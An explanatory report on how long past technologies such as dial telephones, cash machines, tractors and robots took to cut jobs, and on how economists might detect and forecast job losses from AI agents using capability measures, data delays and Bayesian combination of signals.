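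Younger women did better. Telephone operating had been a common first job, and as many as 15% of women born around 1900 may have done it at some point. Yet after a city switched to dial, young women entering the labor market were as likely to find work as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places the Depression had hit hard.

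### Bank tellers

The first US cash machine opened in New York in 1969, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Bessen (2015) used bank tellers in *Toil and Technology* to argue that automating tasks need not eliminate jobs. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers at a typical urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more time selling financial products and getting to know customers.

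Multiplying Bessen's two changes gives 13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93, so the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to make up for all of them. But the national number of tellers grew from 453,150 in 1999 to 556,320 in 2010, according to government figures quoted by ATM Marketplace, a trade publication.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035. Its counts imply a 39% drop since 2010, while the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline at nearly 30%. The Bureau attributes the falling demand mainly to online banking. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but banks have been closing them because customers can now do things like deposit a check by phone.

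Forecasters who relied on the earlier period underestimated how quickly teller jobs would disappear. Metro reported that the Bureau had projected a fall in the number of tellers from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024. In 2017 the Bureau again projected a fall of around 8%, this time by 2026, but Bankrate (2019) noted that tellers had lost that many jobs within a year. In 2018, when there were 472,000 tellers, Brookings was still presenting theirs as an occupation that had survived automation.

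The lesson drawn from bank tellers also depends on the end year chosen. An article in Fortune (2026) draws a lesson for AI from the stability of teller jobs between 1980 and 2010. If it had covered the years through 2025, the occupation would have looked like a case of delayed job loss.

### Tractors

Gasoline tractors date from 1892, but fewer than a quarter of US farms had one in 1940. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri built a model in which farmers adopt a tractor as soon as it is profitable. The model reproduced the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960 fairly well. They concluded that farmers' caution and lack of credit, which historians have often blamed for slow adoption of this kind, aren't necessary to explain it.

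Suppose a tractor costs a farmer $500 a year more than a team of horses but saves 1,000 hours of labor. If farmhands earn 30 cents an hour, the tractor saves only $300 in wages, so the farmer keeps the horses. The tractor becomes worth buying if its extra cost falls below $300 or wages rise above 50 cents. Early tractors were expensive for what they could do, and farm wages were low, especially during the Depression. Tractors then got better and cheaper, and wages rose sharply in the 1940s.

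Farm jobs disappeared fastest in the same period. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farm employment fell from about 13.6 million in 1910 to 11 million in 1940, then to 7 million by 1960. It's hard to say how many of those jobs tractors eliminated, because better factory pay also drew workers off farms and gave farmers a reason to buy machines. Some farmers bought tractors because their workers had already left.

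### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900, and only slightly more than half by the early 1920s. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster at about that time, four decades after the power stations opened.

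Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on a single story and arrange machines in the order of the work. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

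US factories employed about as many people at the end of the 1920s as at the start, even though they produced much more. Without that rise in productivity, they might have needed more workers, or they might have sold less because their goods would have cost more.

### Industrial robots

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961. The best-known studies of how robots affected jobs cover the early 1990s to 2007 and reach conflicting conclusions.

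In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local areas of the United States by how suited their industries were to robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Robots did not significantly reduce total hours worked, but low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

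Both studies could be right. When a car factory replaces workers with robots, those workers spend less in local shops, which may then cut jobs too. A comparison of industries misses the shops' job losses, which a comparison of local areas includes. An industry that uses robots may also sell more because its prices fall, which protects jobs there, perhaps by taking sales from competitors elsewhere. The studies also cover different countries, with different employment laws and unions.

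Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that German areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services. Most existing employees kept their jobs, often with new tasks. The losses fell mainly on young people, who had fewer manufacturing jobs to enter.

The American result also shows that a technology can eliminate jobs long before most employers use it. US employers added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied.

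### What decided how long it took?

| Technology | First available | Spread | When US jobs fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones | 1889 | Half of AT&T's network by the mid-1930s | At once in each city, but nationally only after 1930 |
| Cash machines | 1969 | Fastest from the mid-1990s | After 2010, mainly because of online banking |
| Tractors | 1892 | Half of farms around 1950 | Mostly after 1940 |
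| Electric motors | 1880s | Half of factory power by the early 1920s | No overall fall in the 1920s |
| Industrial robots | 1961 | Still rare in 2007 | From the 1990s, in areas with more robots |

Jobs fell most abruptly where a machine took over nearly everything a worker did. AT&T expected dial equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%, because connecting local calls was most of their work. Cash machines handled deposits and withdrawals, but tellers still had enough other work for banks to keep them.

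Growing demand could hide or offset the losses, as it had in cotton textiles. Americans made more phone calls and banks opened more branches, so employment held up nationally even as each telephone exchange or bank branch needed fewer people. But a later technology can also take demand away. The spread of cash machines couldn't have predicted when teller jobs would fall, because the fall also depended on the smartphone, which hadn't been invented yet.

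Reorganization and wages mostly affected how soon employers adopted a technology in a way that saved labor. Factory owners could buy a motor decades before they had a building that made good use of it. Farmers and telephone companies could buy working machines but waited until the savings exceeded the cost. Employers reached that point at different times, which is one reason national adoption took so long even though each telephone exchange switched overnight.

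We can't infer the typical delay from these cases, because they aren't a representative sample. Economists study telephone operators partly because the change was sudden and easy to date, and bank tellers became a well-known example because it was surprising that their jobs survived. Few people write about occupations that shrank gradually for several reasons at once, or about machines that were supposed to replace workers and never caught on. These omissions probably make job loss look more sudden and more certain than it usually is.

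### Will AI be faster?

Businesses don't need to build a new factory to use AI. Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives how their companies would divide their AI spending in 2026. Small companies expected to spend 64% of it on subscriptions, services and training, and only 7% on hardware. For large companies, the figures were 55% and 13%. Among companies that hadn't invested in AI by the end of 2025, only 18% gave cost as a reason.

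Low upfront costs also mean that small firms don't have to wait decades, as small telephone exchanges did. In October 2026, 23.3% of US firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the 22.1% of firms with 10 to 19, according to Willison. Use is still much higher among the largest firms.

People have also adopted generative AI quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. Only about 20% of people used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about the same share used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one.

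The CFO Survey doesn't support similar claims about businesses, though it is sometimes cited for them. Baslandze and colleagues describe one of their charts as comparing how fast firms adopted AI and earlier information technology, but the chart shows dollar amounts. For the earlier wave, it plots investment in software and information equipment from 1960 to 2000, and for AI, data center construction, imports of large computers and the information sector's investment since 2010. A few technology companies can raise those AI figures enormously without any change in how many ordinary businesses use AI.

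The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology can spread no faster than people, organizations and laws can adapt, however fast it improves. They cite factory electrification as a precedent. They also object to comparisons like the one by Bick and his colleagues, because trying a free chatbot takes far less commitment than buying a computer did in the 1980s. In 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

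That estimate is now two years old, and people use AI for much more work today. But their broader argument doesn't depend on the estimate, and AT&T's history supports that argument. Even a narrow task was hard to automate when so many other tasks depended on it. Companies report similar obstacles with AI. Of those that hadn't invested in it by the end of 2025, 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it and 36% had privacy concerns.

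When a job disappears will probably depend more on how much an employer has to reorganize to automate it than on how fast AI spreads overall. A publisher that buys translations from freelancers can send the next document to an AI system without changing anything else about its business. A hospital that wants AI to schedule operations has to connect it to staff rosters, equipment and patients' records, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The translators could lose work within months, while the schedulers might keep their jobs for years. AI could shorten that delay if it can do much of the reorganizing itself, for example by writing the software that connects a hospital's systems. Earlier machines couldn't help with their own installation, so history offers little guidance on how much time this would save.

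AI is also improving as it spreads. Tractors and telephone switches did too, which gave some buyers a reason to wait, because a farmer who bought a tractor too early was stuck with it for years. Companies have less reason to wait when they can subscribe to AI by the month. Even so, 42% of the companies that hadn't invested in AI said the technology was still too immature.

These differences could shorten the delay between AI becoming able to do a job and workers losing it, but they also make adoption figures harder to interpret. When AT&T switched an exchange to dial, it no longer needed most of the operators there. A firm that tells the Census Bureau it uses AI may only have bought a few chatbot subscriptions. If its supplier later upgrades those subscriptions to include agents that can do whole jobs, the firm could start cutting staff years after it first reported using AI.

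## How long after AI can do the work does each signal move?

Evidence of a hiring cut may reach economists within days or take more than two years, depending on the source. The time employers take to cut hiring after AI can do the work is much harder to estimate. By early 2026, AI agents could complete many software tasks that take a person a full working day. Firms' use of AI kept growing that year, but neither job postings nor payroll records showed a sudden drop in demand for software developers. Most employment studies use data from before those agents existed.

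### Four delays

Economists can see job loss from AI only after an employer buys a system that can do the work, changes how its staff work so that it needs fewer of them, and then hires fewer people. Someone must then collect and publish the figures.

A firm that already pays for a chatbot may get agents in the next update, so adopting them can take no time. Changing the work usually takes longer, and as of last winter most firms using AI had changed nothing else about the business. Once an employer needs fewer people, hiring can fall within weeks, but total employment falls slowly as people leave. Employers can also cut hiring before they buy any AI if they expect it to do the work soon.

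Suppose an insurer takes six months to buy an AI agent that handles claims, a year to reorganize the department around it and three months to cut hiring. If payroll figures come out six weeks later, economists see the first effect almost two years after AI could do the work. Employers with little to reorganize, such as the publisher that buys freelance translations, could make cuts within months, so we can't infer from the earliest job losses how long the rest will take.

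### How old are the figures?

The table shows the delay between the end of the period that each source covers and its publication.

| Source | Period covered | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online job postings | To November 30, 2026 | Same day | Days |
| BTOS | Two weeks at a time | Every two weeks | Weeks |
| Official job openings (JOLTS) | October 2026 | December 1, 2026 | One month |
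| ADP payroll study | To June 2026 | August 12, 2026 | Six weeks |
| Tucker's administrative records | To mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | 9–11 months |
| Annual Business Survey | 2020–2022 | Fall 2024 | Nearly two years |

The postings row uses *What job postings say about work* (2026) by MobiusEngine, a company that reads employers' career sites every day and rebuilds its charts weekly. Half of new US postings disappear within 28 days and 32% within two weeks, so collecting them only once a month would miss many. The date for job openings comes from Inside INdiana Business.

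Annual surveys are slower than the table suggests, because the wait for results starts only when the survey period ends. If a firm began using AI in January 2022, the Annual Business Survey's results didn't include that use until almost three years later.

Much of the best evidence on employment is therefore too old to reflect agents that complete day-long tasks. The Danish workplace records end in December 2024, and the comparison between ADP's records and the American Community Survey also stops in 2024. Tucker's records end in mid-2025, and the data in the Dallas Fed's study of young workers end in September 2025.

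ADP's records run to June 2026 and Ahn and Carollo's unemployment figures to May, so both include a few months when such agents were available. Both end well before November, when the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out. The monthly jobs report covers November, but the household survey behind its unemployment figures is too small to isolate a group such as young programmers.

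### When could agents do a day's programming?

We can see how these delays work by following one capability, completing software tasks that take a person about eight hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It has paid professionals and AI agents attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the task's length. The length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon refers to human working time, not the agent's, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

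*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. METR published that measurement in February, so agents probably passed eight hours around the start of 2026.

The date is approximate because METR had few very long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that errors in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly change how fast horizons grow.

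METR released new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish, called their horizon, was doubling every 3.6 months. At that speed, a horizon estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 changes the estimated date of a capability by a little over four months, which is small compared with the years that employers may take to respond.

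### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

The kind of work matters much more. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. The people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. METR gives these as reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

Records from inside AI companies suggest that horizons are shorter for ordinary work than for METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If we take three hours as the 50% horizon for this work and 40 hours as the horizon on METR's tasks, METR's is about 13 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon for this work would reach 40 hours in just over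 a year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At the same doubling speed, these gaps would take about a year and a half to close. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that slower growth continued, the gap would take longer to close.

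This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would make an 80% success rate hard to reach for even a very good agent. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's systems could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

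AI's need for direction matters for employment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. A model can save an employee many hours and still fall short of that standard.

We could therefore date the capability to early 2026 for self-contained tasks, or to 2027 or later for ordinary work. If developers' jobs began to disappear in 2028, the delay would be about two years from the first date but perhaps only one from the second.

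### What had happened to developers by late 2026?

| Period | Software tasks agents could do | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 5 hours | 17.3% of firms used AI; software postings were recovering |
| February–June 2026 | About 12 hours, then longer | 20.6% of firms used AI by mid-May; software postings were still recovering; the gap for young workers was widening no faster |
| September–November 2026 | About a working week | 25.0% of firms used AI; demand for engineers had stalled |

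Some software companies changed how they work almost at once. By September, OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at a time. Most employers will be slower because, unlike OpenAI, they don't build these agents and have to find out about them and negotiate a purchase first.

The Census Bureau's survey can't measure how much slower, because a firm that replaced its chatbots with agents in 2026 answered yes, that it used AI, both before and after. The published figures also don't separate software companies. As Allen notes, the professional services sector combines computer services firms with lawyers, accountants and advertising agencies.

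In the ADP data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that employment since November 2022 has fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. The pattern is similar for customer service representatives. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasts a 20% fall in young developers' employment with a 15% rise in software job listings. Both can be true because senior and AI-related roles led the recovery in listings. Young developers' employment was falling long before AI agents could do a day's programming, so they can't have started the decline.

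The stall in demand for engineers that Rachitsky reported in November fits the timing of the new agents better. The wider technology job market was still growing fast, mostly outside software, so a general slump in technology hiring does not obviously explain the stall. But it could also be a recovery levelling off after employers filled the posts they had left empty. If agents are the cause, engineering postings should fall further over the next few months while companies keep producing more software.

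### Why a steady delay would help

If jobs were always lost three years after AI became able to do the work, forecasting would be easy. We could use what AI became able to do in 2026 to predict the effect on jobs in 2029. Even a much longer delay wouldn't be a problem if it were constant.

In an invented occupation, AI becomes able to do the work of another 50,000 people each year from January 2026, and employers eventually cut all of those jobs. A forecaster assumes a three-year delay.

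| True delay | Losses begin | Error in the forecast date | Jobs lost by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2027 | Two years too late | 150,000 |
| 3 years | January 2029 | None | 50,000 |
| 6 years | January 2032 | Three years too early | 0 |

The forecaster expects a three-year delay and 50,000 job losses by January 2030. A one-year delay would mean 150,000 losses by then, and a six-year delay would mean none. The three cases look identical until January 2027. If no losses have appeared by that date, the forecaster can rule out the one-year delay but still can't tell whether the delay is three years or six.

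A delay that changes causes a different problem. Suppose it is three years for work that AI learns to do in January 2026, but shrinks steadily to one year for work that AI learns to do in January 2028. Both effects then arrive in January 2029, along with those of everything AI learned in between. The occupation would lose 100,000 jobs at once, although AI had improved at a constant rate. In general:

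date of job loss = date of capability + delay

If the delay between AI being able to do the work and job losses shrinks by half a year for every year of progress, job losses arrive twice as fast as the capability did. If the delay grows by a year for every year of progress, they arrive half as fast. In either case, a forecaster who assumed the delay would stay the same as for earlier AI would get the pace wrong, even if they had measured that earlier delay perfectly.

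The delay before firms adopt AI may already have changed. Highfill and Samuels found that firms' use of AI first fell short of their expectations, then exceeded them, and later matched them. The match could mean that firms' forecasts improved rather than that adoption became more regular. The delays after adoption could shorten if AI agents do much of the reorganizing, or lengthen because the employers with the least to reorganize will probably adopt first and those that follow would take longer.

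### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts about AI and jobs often mix predictions about what AI will be able to do with predictions about how employers will respond. Forecasters have had more opportunity to check the first kind, and they have both overestimated and underestimated AI's abilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), group members Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% with more data.

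Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too low. By November the longest horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, which was around the top of her range, though METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

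The AI Futures Project has also shortened its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

It is hard to tell what time horizon an AI would need to reach that point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would be enough to define it. In August they therefore added measures of how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn. Revenue also helps in studying employment, because it shows when customers start paying for AI.

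In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

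Outsiders can't fully check this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Several of the group's simpler methods also extend recent trends, including one based on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. These methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They use much of the same evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts.

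### Forecasts of job loss

The November forecast does not give a date for job losses. If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and employers took one to six years to respond, the losses would begin between the end of 2028 and the end of 2033. Such an AI might help employers reorganize much faster, while laws or customers' preferences could protect some jobs for longer.

Forecasts of AI's effect on employment differ widely. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Finance executives in the CFO Survey expected AI to reduce US employment by just under 0.4% in 2026.

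Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the upheaval Amodei described had not happened after 18 months, but the five-year period he gave does not end until May 2030. The CFO Survey's forecast period ends this month, but we can't judge the forecast from total employment because nobody can observe the same economy without AI.

Forecasts of the number of people in an occupation are easier to score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of bank tellers to fall by about 8% between 2014 and 2024, and by 2025 it had fallen by about 35%. This example covers only one occupation and an older technology, so it isn't enough to conclude that forecasts of job loss are usually too low.

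Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have been more accurate, but they cover only the next six months, and a firm largely controls whether it buys AI.

### Combining the signals

Since every source can mislead, forecasters should decide in advance how to combine them, starting with which occupations and comparison groups to use and how large a change would count. An economist who watches 20 occupations, each with a 5% chance of a large fall by luck, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such fall and could easily attribute it to AI afterwards.

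They should also require the same change to appear in sources with different weaknesses. Two job sites are a weak check on each other, because AI-written advertisements could inflate the numbers on both. The ADP study and the Stanford dashboard aren't independent checks either, because both use the same company's payroll records. A fall in postings is better evidence that employers are recruiting fewer people if it also appears in government hiring records.

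But a weak labor market would reduce postings and hires too. What matters is how much likelier a signal is if AI is displacing workers than if the labor market is simply weak. Bayes' rule gives the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal under displacement ÷ chance of the signal under a weak market)

This example and its probabilities are invented. A forecaster wants to know why insurers are hiring fewer claims clerks. To keep the arithmetic simple, she considers only two explanations, AI displacement and a weak labor market, though both could be true. She starts with a 20% probability of displacement, or odds of 0.25, and chooses three signals before looking at the data.

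| Signal | Chance under displacement | Chance under a weak market | Ratio | Probability of displacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postings for claims clerks fall 10% relative to similar jobs | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Payroll records also show a 10% relative fall in hires | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 36% |
| Each clerk settles 10% more claims, with no growth in the backlog | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 70% |

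The payroll records hardly change her estimate. Once postings have fallen, she expects hires to fall under either explanation, so the records mostly confirm that hiring fell and are weak evidence of why. If she had treated them as independent evidence with a ratio of 2, she would have finished at 80% instead of 70%.

Claims per clerk are more useful because insurers have less reason to find a faster way of working in a weak market. If claims per clerk had not risen by 10%, she should have counted that as evidence against displacement. The chance of seeing no such rise is 40% if AI is displacing clerks and 85% if the market is weak, so her estimate of displacement would have dropped from 36% to 21%.

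Her starting estimate still matters. The same three signals would raise an estimate of 5% to about 32%, and one of 50% to about 90%. People who started with different estimates could narrow their disagreement by agreeing on further tests, such as whether hiring falls more at insurers that have given claims to AI agents than at similar insurers that haven't.
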